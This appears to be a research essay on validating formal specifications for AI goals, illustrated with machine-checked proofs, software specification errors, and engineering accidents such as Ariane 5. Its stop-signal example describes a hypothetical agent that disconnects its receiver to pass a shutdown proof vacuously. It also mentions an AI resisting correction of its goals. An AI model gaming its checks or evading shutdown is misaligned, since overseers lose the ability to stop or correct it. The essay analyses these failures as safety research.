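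A commenter on the post thought the problem was worse, because better tools for writing specifications would only move it. Formalising replaces the question of whether a claim is true of the world with two others: whether it follows from the specification, which a machine can check, and whether the specification captures the world, which nobody can check from inside the formal system. The commenter wanted more research on validation, and von Hippel agreed.

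The commenter is right that the uncheckable question remains, but splitting it off could still save a lot of work. Suppose agents submit 1,000 training methods and an expert needs 100 hours to judge each one, or 100,000 hours in total. If all the methods come with proofs, experts could spend 10,000 hours looking for faults in the formal goal and still save most of their time. But an error in the goal would affect all 1,000 grades. If there is a 10% chance that the goal is seriously wrong, a thousand valid proofs would not reduce it, just as ten papers with a shared assumption gave much less evidence than ten independent ones.

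### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that checking a proof can take less work and be more reliable than judging the research directly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. An internal AI model had generated the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

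The communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria. The statement had to be correct, and experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib. The code had to compile without errors. It had to prove exactly that statement, which two independent tools confirmed. Finally, the proof had to be valid, and it passed several checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

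Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks on the day of the release. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the entire proof in less than 28 minutes.

At that point people had yet to understand how the proof worked. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people understood them and put this one last. Mathematicians usually become confident in a proof by understanding it, but here they could be confident before they understood it.

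The result of a machine check also doesn't depend on how well a proof is written. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used AI to prove a result about frictionless fluids. Buckmaster called the first version he saw the most horrendous proof he had ever read, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. But by 22 August they had a version that Lean accepted. A human referee might well have given up on the proof, or accepted a wrong one that was better written.

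Putting a proof into Lean takes extra work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve a problem about fluids, and another AI model took 17 more to write the solution in Lean and verify it. Proof checkers can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how AI found several that year, which prompted developers to write more checkers and prove some of them correct. He had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug unless asked to.

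These results are strong evidence that checking can take little effort and be reliable once people have a suitable statement and a proof. But a formal goal for AI would be a very different statement. Mathematicians had agreed on how to state the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it, and the statement fits on a page. At 50 characters a line, the 17 million lines of the proof come to less than one gigabyte, whereas just stating Leike's theorem about a model like GPT-3 would take at least 175 gigabytes. The Riemann hypothesis also involves no assumptions about the physical world, so its proof is no evidence that people can get such assumptions right.

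### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem

Even in mathematics, people can disagree about whether a correct proof answers the right question. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. The Princeton mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official statement of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, in 2000.

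To give solvers some leeway, Fefferman accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two of them concern a fluid that fills all of space. Let u₀ be the fluid's velocity at the start and f an outside force, such as gravity. Both must be smooth and must die away quickly at great distances. Let S(u₀, f) mean that the equations have a smooth solution with limited energy for all time. The two statements are then:

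- Smoothness: for every u₀, S(u₀, 0) is true.
- Breakdown: for some u₀ and some f, S(u₀, f) is false.

The remaining two are the same claims about a flow that repeats regularly in space.

The smoothness and breakdown statements could both be true, if a fluid always flows smoothly without a force but a suitable force can make it break down. The negation of smoothness is that S(u₀, 0) is false for some u₀, meaning that a fluid breaks down with no force at all. That would also prove the breakdown statement, because zero counts as a smooth force, but proving the breakdown statement wouldn't necessarily disprove smoothness.

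In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved the breakdown statement. In the theorem in OpenAI's paper, a smooth force acts within a limited region on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid's speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, while its energy stays finite. Without the force, the fluid would stay at rest, so the theorem doesn't contradict the smoothness statement.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as apparently settled, and Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled. In Joseph Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the mathematician Luis Silvestre agrees that OpenAI settled the official problem but says the most important one remained open. Most researchers had wanted to know whether a fluid could break down by itself, but OpenAI's solution applied a force to the fluid. Three mathematicians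 soon proved that OpenAI's method could not work without the force. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach behind the method, defended including a force because every fluid we know of is subject to one.

Howlett's claim that the AI exploited a loophole is a little unfair to the agents, since OpenAI had given all four statements to different groups of them, and Fefferman had deliberately allowed a force. But the outcome is still a warning about optimisation, because about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and succeeded on a version that let them design the force.

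In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved breakdown without a force. As Tao describes it, they built an approximate solution on a computer and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. They also supplied a Lean version of the proof. A proof checker could verify this proof and OpenAI's, but it could not have shown in September that most experts cared more about the unforced problem.

Fefferman's statement had another flaw, which he corrected in a list of errata. For flows that repeat in space, he had not explicitly required the pressure to repeat too. Without that condition, the pressure could fall steadily in one direction and push the whole fluid along, even with no outside force. An expert omitted this condition in a field with exact definitions and a long history, so people who write formal goals for AI should expect to omit conditions too.

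Mathematicians noticed the gap between the two versions because they already knew which one they cared about. The gap did little harm, and the unforced problem stayed open for about ten more weeks. With an AI's goal, people would have to notice a similar gap before deploying the AI.

Understanding a proof can help them do that. The mathematicians who showed that OpenAI's method needed the force had to study how the method worked, which a checker doesn't do. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) calls solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for mathematical understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) likewise says that its prize rules concern broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness. Someone who only wants a safe AI might accept a proof that nobody understands,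 but only if they were sure it proved the right theorem.

### Grading a stop signal

A smaller example makes it possible to compare different ways of grading. Suppose that researchers want an agent that people can switch off, and they choose this specification: whenever the agent receives a stop signal, it halts at the next step. In symbols, for every step t,

Received(t) → Halted(t + 1).

The arrow means "if the left side is true, then so is the right side". Logicians count such a statement as true whenever its left side is false.

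The researchers receive three submissions:

- Submission A halted in 1,000 out of 1,000 tests, but it has no proof.
- Submission B has a proof. It looks for a signal at every step and halts at the next one if it finds any.
- Submission C also has a proof. It disconnects its receiver as soon as it starts, so Received(t) is always false.

If the researchers grade by proof, B and C tie, because both proofs are valid and the checker accepts them. C's proof may even be easier to write, because it only has to show that the receiver is off. Submission A doesn't pass, although it may well be safe.

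Many useful pieces of research will have no proof, so the researchers might prefer a grade that allows for degrees. They could estimate an upper bound on the probability of a violation, much as ARC hopes to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. Let p be the probability that submission A fails to halt after a signal. The probability that it passes all 1,000 tests is then

(1 − p)^1000.

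This equals 5% when p is about 0.003. The tests therefore show, with 95% confidence, that A fails after at most about 3 in 1,000 signals. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. The bound would not be reliable for an agent that could recognise a test and behave differently.

B's proof lowers B's probability of a violation to 0. C's score depends on what the researchers measure. If they measure the probability that an agent receives a signal and fails to halt, C scores 0 and ties with B again. But they could instead measure the probability that an agent fails to halt given that it has received a signal. A careful researcher would then want to know why C has no score, since calculating it means dividing 0 by 0.

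The researchers could also search for counterexamples, perhaps with the help of another AI. A counterexample would be a run in which the agent receives a signal and keeps going. They might discover that submission A ignores signals that arrive while it is saving a file. If they find nothing, their confidence in A should depend on how thoroughly they searched. They will find no counterexamples for B and C, because the proofs rule them out.

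| Way of grading | Submission A | Submission B | Submission C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | No proof | Pass | Pass |
| Probability of receiving a signal and not halting | At most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence | 0 | 0 |
| Search for counterexamples | Depends on the search | None exist | None exist |

C matches B in all three rows and ranks ahead of A because it has a proof. Anyone who needed to stop an agent would prefer B, probably accept A, and have no use for C. Pressing the stop button once would reveal the problem with C. Reading its proof would probably reveal it too, but the researchers adopted a proof checker so that they wouldn't have to read every proof.

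They could repair the specification by referring to the signal that the operator sends:

Sent(t) → Halted(t + 1).

C now fails, because the operator can send a signal and C will keep running. But B loses its proof as well, since that proof covered only signals that B receives. B's authors need an assumption about the world outside their code, and the obvious one is that the agent receives every signal the operator sends:

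Sent(t) → Received(t).

But this assumption also lets C pass again. C never receives a signal, so assuming that it receives every signal the operator sends implies that the operator never sends one. The repaired specification then holds at every step because its left side is always false. To exclude C, the researchers would have to assume only that signals reach the agent's receiver, and require each submission to prove that the receiver stays connected.

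## Errors in specifications

In the stop-signal example, the specification was exact and the proof was valid, yet nobody could stop the agent that passed. The second premise, that the goal matched what people wanted, was false. Too few formal goals for AI exist to show how often this would happen. But people have written specifications for computer programs since the 1960s, and their mistakes show how hard it can be to specify even a simple task.

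### Sorting three numbers

Suppose that a program receives three numbers, each of them 1, 2 or 3, and has to sort them. It could return any of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lists. A programmer might specify that the output must be in order, meaning that no number is smaller than the one before it. Ten of the 27 lists meet this condition:

111, 112, 113, 122, 123, 133, 222, 223, 233, 333.

For the input 312, only 123 is correct, but the specification also allows the other nine lists, so a program that always returns 111 would pass. There are 27 possible inputs and ten permitted outputs for each, so 10^27 different mappings from inputs to outputs satisfy the specification, and only one of them is sorting. If the programmer adds that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, only one output is permitted for each input.

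Without that second condition, the specification is too weak, because it accepts results that nobody wants. A smaller weakness is harder to see. A programmer who finds "rearrangement" awkward to define might instead require the output to have the same total as the input. For 3, 1, 2, this rules out eight of the nine wrong lists but still accepts 2, 2, 2.

A specification can also be too strong. If each number in the output has to be larger than the one before it, the program can still sort 3, 1, 2, but it has no permitted output for 2, 1, 2. In total, 21 of the 27 inputs contain a repeated number and so have no permitted output.

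The table counts what each version allows. With 27 inputs and 27 outputs there are 729 possible pairs, of which 27 are correct.

| The output must be | Outputs allowed for 3, 1, 2 | Pairs allowed, out of 729 |
|---|---|---|
| In order | 10 | 270 |
| In order, with the same total as the input | 2 | 46 |
| In order, and a rearrangement of the input | 1 | 27 |
| Strictly increasing, and a rearrangement of the input | 1 | 6 |

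Other specifications are contradictory. If the programmer asks for a rearrangement that is in increasing order but starts with the largest number, no rearrangement of 3, 1, 2 meets both requirements. When requirements contradict each other, at least no program can pass. But every program passes if the contradiction is among the assumptions, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

An incomplete specification leaves out a case, such as what a program that sorts numbers should do if one of the inputs is a letter. A specification can also be precise about the wrong thing. For example, a hospital might use the program to sort patients by time of arrival when the nurses need them sorted by urgency. All the conditions on sorting could be right, and checking them against one another would not reveal the mistake.

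### Naur's line breaks

In 1969 the computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program that breaks a text into lines, with a proof that it was correct. His specification required the program to break lines only where the text has a blank or a newline character, fill each line as far as possible, and keep every line within a maximum length.

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart later found seven errors in the program, some of them serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (Colyer, 2016), a summary of a 1985 article by the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer. They used the program as an example in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), which defended testing at a time when some researchers thought only proofs could show that a program worked. One error was that the program never printed the last word of a text unless a blank or newline followed it. The specification itself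 didn't cover words longer than a line, or say whether two blanks in a row end one word or two.

Ralph London corrected one of Naur's errors and proved several properties of the new version, including that any word the program printed would be correct. This second proof also missed the lost word, because nobody had required the program to print all the words.

Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a more careful specification, four times as long as Naur's. Meyer found faults in it. For example, if the text contained a word that was too long, the output had to match the input up to the point of the error, but that point could be the last letter that fitted or the end of the last acceptable word. Meyer also objected that the specification treated the input as both a series of characters and a series of words. A reader of Colyer's summary disagreed, because a series of characters can be viewed as a series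 of words.

Meyer's remedy was to write the specification in mathematics and then translate it back into English. *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (Meyer, 2018) explains that anyone who tries to define a correct output mathematically soon notices that none exists for a text with an overlong word. The resulting English specification covers that case and is about half as long as Goodenough and Gerhart's.

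Meyer's specification isn't equivalent to Naur's, however. Naur required each line to be filled as far as possible, while Meyer required as few newlines as possible. If a line holds six characters and the text is "a b cccc", Naur's rule requires the first line to be "a b" and the second "cccc". Meyer's also allows "a" followed by "b cccc", since that uses one newline as well. Users might not mind which they get, but three sets of experts had now specified a task that takes three short rules to describe, and they had not all specified the same task.

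### Mistakes in formal specifications

Most of the faults in the line-breaking specifications came from ordinary English, but researchers made similar mistakes when they wrote specifications in logic. Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz collected 12 published examples of errors or confusing points in programs, many of which teachers were using to demonstrate careful programming. Their paper is an appendix to a report by Gerhart (1976), *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*.

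Several authors specified sorting only as putting a list in order. As earlier writers had noticed, a program that sets every number to 0 meets that specification. Specifications for searching a table often did not require the table to stay the same, so a program could write the item into the table and then report finding it.

A specification for testing whether a number is prime had a less obvious fault. The program was supposed to set a variable J to 0 for a prime and to 1 for any other number. The formal version had the structure

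(J = 0 → condition 1) and (J = 1 → condition 2).

A program that sets J to 2 makes both left sides false, so both statements are true and the program passes without being tested. Submission C exploited the same feature of logic when it disconnected its receiver.

Gerhart had made one of the mistakes herself, in her doctoral thesis. A magic square is a grid filled with the whole numbers from 1 up to the number of cells, in which every row, every column and both main diagonals have the same sum. Her thesis proved a magic-square program correct against a specification that required only the equal sums, which a grid of zeros also has. She explained that she became absorbed in the difficult number theory the proof needed and forgot the condition on which numbers fill the grid. A computer science professor reportedly set the same incomplete specification as homework, and a student handed in a program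 that filled the grid with zeros.

These cases don't give an error rate, because Gerhart and Yelowitz found them in their normal reading rather than by sampling. Some weren't exactly mistakes. Authors who specified only that the output list be in order sometimes meant to deal separately with the requirement that it be a rearrangement of the input, since a program that only swaps numbers clearly never loses any. In another case, Gerhart and Yelowitz couldn't tell whether the specification was wrong even after exchanging letters with the author, which they considered a failure in itself.

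They also concluded that "the errors are not deep". Ordinary testing or working through a program by hand would have exposed most of them, including several in programs that had proofs. This is encouraging for anyone who has to check a specification, but how easy the errors are to spot depends on the task. People know what a sorted list looks like, so they can tell at a glance that a list of zeros is wrong.

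### Missing requirements on spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers write much larger specifications and have strong reasons to get them right. Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft as complete systems. She classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had made the mistake likely.

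About half of these faults, 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, were in functions that the software had but performed incorrectly. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Colyer, 2017) reports that faults within a component occurred mainly because people failed to recognise or understand the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind involved a missing requirement. Errors that didn't affect safety more often came from the design stage.

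Lutz's results partly support formal specification, which she recommended. If a programmer misunderstands a requirement in the specification, the program won't satisfy it and a proof attempt will fail, but the proof can succeed if the specification omits the requirement. A later NASA review (2013) similarly traced most of 130 root causes of software problems to a poor understanding of requirements and designs, and only a minority to coding errors.

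Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, read 463 reports of unexpected behaviour during tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, and nearly 200 reports of critical problems on seven spacecraft already in flight. Engineers responded to 218 of the test reports by changing the flight software, and in 46 of these cases (21%) the cause was a missing or incomplete requirement. Of the 44 flight reports that led to software changes, 11 (25%) had the same cause. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because only the flight reports were limited to critical problems. But the problems in flight show that testing hadn't found all the missing requirements.

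Seven of the 11 requirements found in flight dealt with events that nobody had planned for. On one mission, a burst of debris temporarily blinded the spacecraft, which then had difficulty determining its position. The other four requirements compensated for hardware that had failed or worn out. In all 11 cases, the engineers could write the new requirement and send new software to the spacecraft.

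Some reports described software that met its requirements but surprised its testers. In one test, they sent commands to a unit that was switched off, expecting it to reject them, but it carried them out when it restarted, as the specification required. Lutz and Mikulski recommend treating such surprises as warnings, because the spacecraft's operators may have the same wrong expectation.

### Specifications that nothing can satisfy

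Some specifications meant for machine-checked proof still contain errors. *Vero* (2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents try to build verified software. Its audit process flags a specification if someone can prove that it is false, that nothing could satisfy it, or that it conflicts with another. In one project, two specifications conflicted over how to classify characters in a common text encoding. In another, three specifications were supposed to hold for every way of comparing two keys, including inconsistent ones that put a before b and b before a.

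The largest group of false specifications contained seven statements about bit strings. Three of them were true only for pairs of strings of equal length but omitted that condition, which neighbouring specifications already included. For the other four, a second auditor rejected the first repair, and the team adopted a different one.

An audit of this type finds specifications that are too strong or contradictory. Those faults are usually found anyway, because an honest attempt to prove the program correct gets stuck. Weak specifications make proofs easier, so a team that has just finished a proof has no particular reason to check whether its specification is too weak.

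### Ways to validate a specification

Engineers have several methods for finding out whether a specification matches what people want, and each depends on a different kind of knowledge.

#### Deriving consequences

An author can work out what follows from the specification and compare it with what they expected. For instance, a sorted list should contain as many 2s as the original. This follows from the complete sorting specification but not from one that only requires the list to be in order, so trying to prove it would reveal that something was missing. The author may also find an unwelcome implication. For example, Kosoy and Appel's theory implied that adding a world full of misery never makes things worse.

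Deriving a specification's consequences and comparing them with what people expect can reveal faults in cases nobody has observed, and it doesn't require a working program. However, it tests only the consequences that someone thinks to derive, and it works only when people are sure what to expect.

#### Trying examples

People can also give the specification an input and an output and check whether it accepts the pair. To find out whether the specification is too weak, they have to include wrong outputs, since a specification that is too weak still accepts all the correct ones.

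Random examples become less useful for finding errors as a specification gets closer to being right. In the sorting example, 702 of the 729 pairs are wrong, and the "in order" specification accepts 243 of those, or about 35%. Someone who tries ten wrong pairs at random therefore has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.65^10) of finding at least one that the specification should have rejected. The "same total" version accepts only 19 wrong pairs, or 2.7%, so ten random trials have only about a 24% chance of finding one.

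Well-chosen examples can expose errors that other examples miss. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a language model had to specify that two numbers have no common factor greater than 1, but it only ruled out pairs in which both were even. This specification correctly rejects 4 and 6, so testing that pair doesn't reveal the mistake, but it wrongly accepts 3 and 6. To choose the second pair, a tester needs some idea of what the specification's author might have got wrong. Goodenough and Gerhart proved that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors, but the theorem is useful only if someone can show that the tests are reliable.

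#### Altering the program

If engineers already have a correct program, they can deliberately break it and check whether it still meets the specification. Consider a sorting program that goes through the list and swaps two neighbours whenever the larger one comes first. An engineer changes it to copy the larger number over the smaller one instead, so it turns 3, 1, 2 into 3, 3, 2 and then into 3, 3, 3. A specification that only requires the output to be in order accepts this result, and the engineer learns that a condition is missing.

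The "same total" version rejects the damaged program because 3, 3, 3 adds up to 9 instead of 6. An alteration would reveal this version's weakness only if it happened to produce 2, 2, 2. Small changes to a good program mostly produce similar programs, so this method can miss a strange program that exploits the specification in some other way. Some alterations also don't change the result, and people have to work out which ones.

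Gerhart and Yelowitz proposed an "absurd program test", in which the tester looks for the shortest program that satisfies the specification, without starting from a good program. If that program obviously fails to do the job, the specification is inadequate. A tester would quickly find the list of zeros, the grid of zeros and the program that sets J to 2.

#### Checking for vacuity

A vacuous specification rules out little or nothing. For a statement of the form "if the agent receives a signal, it halts", a tester can check whether the agent receives a signal in any possible run. Submission C would fail this check. A proof that doesn't use all its assumptions is a related clue. Gerhart and Yelowitz noticed that the proof about prime numbers didn't need the condition on the input, which suggested that the specification required too little.

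A computer can do much of this work without knowing what the specification is for. But many weak specifications aren't vacuous. A specification that requires only that the output be "in order" rules out 17 of the 27 possible outputs, so it would pass a vacuity check. *Re:Form* (2025) analyses 115 failed specifications written by a language model, of which 60 were too weak and only 4 were trivial.

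#### Writing a second specification

Two people can specify the same task separately and then try to prove that their versions are equivalent. One might define a rearrangement by counting how often each number occurs, and the other by matching each position in the output with a position in the input. If one of them made a mistake, the proof will fail, and a counterexample may show where the versions differ. Gerhart and Yelowitz suggested that one person could also do this by writing the second version later.

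Language models have made it easier to produce a second version of a specification. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), a system based on these models translated engineering requirements into formal properties, and 79% of the results were logically equivalent to properties that people had written. Some differences arose because the system misinterpreted a requirement, but the researchers also found a human error in the earlier study they used for comparison.

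Two versions of a specification can still omit the same detail. Gerhart and the professor who set the homework both described a magic square without saying which numbers it should contain. Gerhart and Yelowitz recommended a reviewer who is "naive" about the problem but critical and familiar with common faults, because someone new to the problem might ask about something that specialists take for granted.

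### Validating an AI's goals

Trying examples, the most obvious way to check a formal goal, works only in part. People agree on many simple cases, such as that an AI shouldn't poison its user, but they agree much less about what a very capable AI should do with its power, which a complete goal has to decide. With QACI, people can't try even the simple cases, because nobody can compute its scores. Meyer's list of faults in specifications includes "wishful thinking", which means describing a feature in a way that nobody can realistically check whether a solution has it. A goal of simply doing what is best for humanity would have this fault, and a mathematical definition that nobody can evaluate may have it too.

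Researchers can test a specification by altering a correct system only if they have a correct system to start from. Nobody has an AI known to pursue a good complete goal, but researchers can build small agents that reliably stop when told to. For example, they could change submission B so that it ignores stop signals while saving a file, then check that the specification rejects it.

The absurd program test requires less, because a researcher can ask what the simplest or least resource-intensive system that satisfies a formal goal would do without having built a good one. For many goals, the answer might be an AI that switches itself off, disables a sensor or does nothing. Researchers would recognise those as failures, as they would a grid of zeros. But they might miss an equivalent of 2, 2, 2, which resembles what they wanted unless they compare the two carefully. Vacuity checks can miss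 the same kind of error.

Deriving consequences probably carries over best to AI goals, since it revealed the problem in Kosoy and Appel's theory before anyone had built an AI that used it. But it works only if people have firm expectations about what a specification should imply. Kosoy and Appel considered accepting the result about misery, whereas nobody would accept a sorting specification that allowed a list of zeros as output. When a moral theory has a surprising consequence, philosophers often disagree about whether to reject the theory or accept the consequence.

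Checking a specification against a second one would raise a similar difficulty. If two groups each wrote a complete goal for an AI, the goals would almost certainly differ, and there would be no agreed answer to show which was right. The differences would still help identify cases that people should think about before choosing either goal.

A developer who discovers an error in the specification of a powerful AI's goals may not get the chance to fix it, because the AI might resist correction. By contrast, Naur's program lost the last word of a text for years without doing much harm, and engineers could send new software to a spacecraft when they discovered a missing requirement.

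The second premise is far easier to support for a single property, such as stopping on command, than for a complete goal. People agree on what counts as stopping, can provoke failures in a safe test, and can try the specification on small agents before relying on it.

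## Wrong assumptions about the environment

Even when a specification expresses exactly what people want, a system proven to meet it may not produce that result, because a proof about a system's effects has to assume something about its environment. In the stop-signal example, the proof helped the operator only if the signal reached the agent. The argument's third premise is that such assumptions hold.

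### Assumptions, specifications and requirements

The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out a way to keep these assumptions apart from everything else in a proof. They published it in 1997 as "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course handout, gives their definitions, which come to roughly this:

- A requirement, R, describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine.
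- A domain assumption, W, describes the world as it would be without the machine, or in spite of it.
- A specification, S, describes behaviour that programmers can build directly into the machine, and that helps to bring about R.

The three fit together as

W, S ⊢ R,

which means that someone can prove R by assuming W and S. Engineers need W because most requirements concern things that a machine can neither sense nor control. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, uses the example of a car that releases its own handbrake. The driver wants the brake to come off when she sets off, but software cannot detect what she wants. It can only read a variable that shows whether the engine is speeding up. A simple version of the design might be:

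- R: the handbrake comes off when the driver wants to set off, and at no other time.
- S: the software releases the handbrake when the variable reads "up", and at no other time.
- W: the variable reads "up" exactly when the engine speeds up, and the engine speeds up exactly when the driver wants to set off.

R follows from W and S in two short steps. But an engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. If a driver parked on a hill turns on the air conditioner, the software releases the handbrake and the car may roll away. Van Lamsweerde concludes that handbrake designers should look into air conditioning, even though it seems unrelated.

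The proof is still correct after the car has rolled down the hill, because it showed only that R is true if W and S are true. It doesn't apply when W is false. If a machine met its specification and the proof was valid, but the requirement still failed, then some assumption in W must have been false.

*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) explains that, for Zave and Jackson, the engineering of requirements is complete once someone has found a suitable pair of assumptions W and specification S. Building a machine that meets S is then largely a technical matter. Programmers can make S true by writing the right code, but not W.

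Some assumptions are safer than others. Van Lamsweerde separates laws of nature, which always hold, from hypotheses, which only tend to hold, such as "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°". His third category is expectations, which are assumptions about what people or other parts of the world will do, such as "The driver presses the accelerator if she wants to set off". The machine can't enforce this, so someone may have to write instructions or train people to follow them.

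### Why a proof cannot reach the world

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. In fact, the moon had risen, and the station was picking up radar signals that had bounced off it.

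In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) thought that proving the system correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers of computer systems begin with a model of the part of the world the system will deal with, and that model leaves some things out. They then write both the program and its specification in terms of the model. A proof of correctness compares the program with the specification, so it does not check whether the model fits the world. The proof could therefore have been valid even if the model of the sky included missiles but not the moon.

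Smith said that computer science had no theory of the relationship between model and world, and that calling programs proven "correct" was misleading, or worse. He preferred the term "relative consistency", because such proofs showed only that two formal descriptions agreed.

Telling designers to be more careful doesn't help much, since a model that left nothing out would be as unmanageable as the world itself. Many traffic lights detect cars by the metal in them, and bicycles often don't contain enough. Smith once saw the lights change for the other road when a tractor was only halfway across a junction, because it was slower than the system's model of traffic allowed for. He also imagined a contract for a refrigerator that has to stay between 3 and 6 degrees. The supplier would rightly blame a customer who put a toaster in it, ran it upside down or unplugged it, but the contract would need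 a clause for every such case, and nobody could list them all.

Simulations have the same limitation, because they are also built from models. Smith argued that, in practice, people trust a program after it has worked for some time in actual use, and they allow for failures during that time. The missile defence system the United States was then planning needed about ten million lines of code and could never have had such a trial.

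The computer scientist Peter Ladkin calls Smith's conclusion about verification "drastic". Smith seems right about what a proof shows, but a proof may still help with what it doesn't show. To prove that the Thule station would raise the alarm only in an attack, someone would have had to write down an assumption such as "nothing except a missile returns a strong radar signal from that part of the sky", and an astronomer who read it might have objected. But people can check only the assumptions they have noticed. The choice of what to put in the model is itself an assumption, and people usually don't write it down.

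### Flight 2904 and the evidence of being on the ground

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. A pilot and a passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) found that the aircraft had been in working order.

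An airliner slows down with its wheel brakes, with thrust reversers that redirect the force of the engines, and with ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Ground spoilers and reversers must not open fully in the air, so the A320's software kept them locked until it detected signs of a landing. One sign was that the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The other was that the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The software required either sign to release the spoilers and the first sign to release the reversers.

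For the spoilers, the scheme looks like this:

- R: once the pilots have selected them, the spoilers open if the aircraft is on the ground, and stay shut if it is in the air.
- S: once the pilots have selected them, the spoilers open if both shock absorbers are compressed or both sets of wheels are turning faster than 72 knots, and otherwise stay shut.
- W: after touchdown, both shock absorbers are compressed or both sets of wheels are turning faster than 72 knots, and neither is true in the air.

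The pilots had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind, so they came in about 20 knots faster than usual and leaned the aircraft to the right against a crosswind. They also had a tailwind. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left gear registered touchdown nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. For those nine seconds the aircraft was at least partly on the ground and W was false. The spoilers and reversers stayed locked, as S required, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed and began to work about four seconds after the left gear came down. Water on the runway made them less effective.

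A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. The aircraft was travelling at about 87 metres per second when it first touched the runway, and it later slowed by an average of about 2.1 metres per second every second. Stopping at that rate takes 87² / (2 × 2.1), or about 1,800 metres. The aircraft had about 2,030 metres of runway left when it first touched down, but only 1,275 by the time the left gear registered as on the ground. The calculation assumes that the brakes would have worked just as well from the first moment. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes, because they landed with far more tailwind than the aircraft's limits allowed and could still have climbed away and tried again. The Commission also said that the design limited what the crew could do, and recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override.

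Only half of W was false. Compressed shock absorbers were good evidence that the aircraft was on the ground, so the spoilers did not open in the air. But W also assumed, wrongly, that an aircraft on the ground will always show this evidence. Engineers could weaken the test to require only one compressed shock absorber, but then a false reading from a single sensor could open the spoilers in flight.

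### Ariane 5 and the reuse of old code

An assumption can also be true for years and then become false when someone moves the software to a new machine. The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996, veered off course about 37 seconds after the launch sequence began, and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the units that measured the rocket's position and movement. Engineers had reused these units from Ariane 4 with almost the same software.

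Part of this software lined up the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after liftoff, but on Ariane 4 it ran for about 40 seconds of the flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in the last few seconds. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

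This part of the software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Programmers had found seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly because they had set a limit of 80% on the computer's workload. They reasoned that these three either couldn't physically get too large or had a wide margin of safety. For the horizontal variable, this was correct on Ariane 4, but horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5.

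Written out in full, the design was:

- R: the main computer receives correct data about the rocket's position and movement throughout the flight.
- S: each unit calculates these data, converts the sideways variable without protection, and shuts down if it detects any error, after which the main computer switches to the other unit.
- W: the sideways variable never exceeds 32,767 while the software is running, and errors come from random hardware faults, which are very unlikely to strike both units at once.

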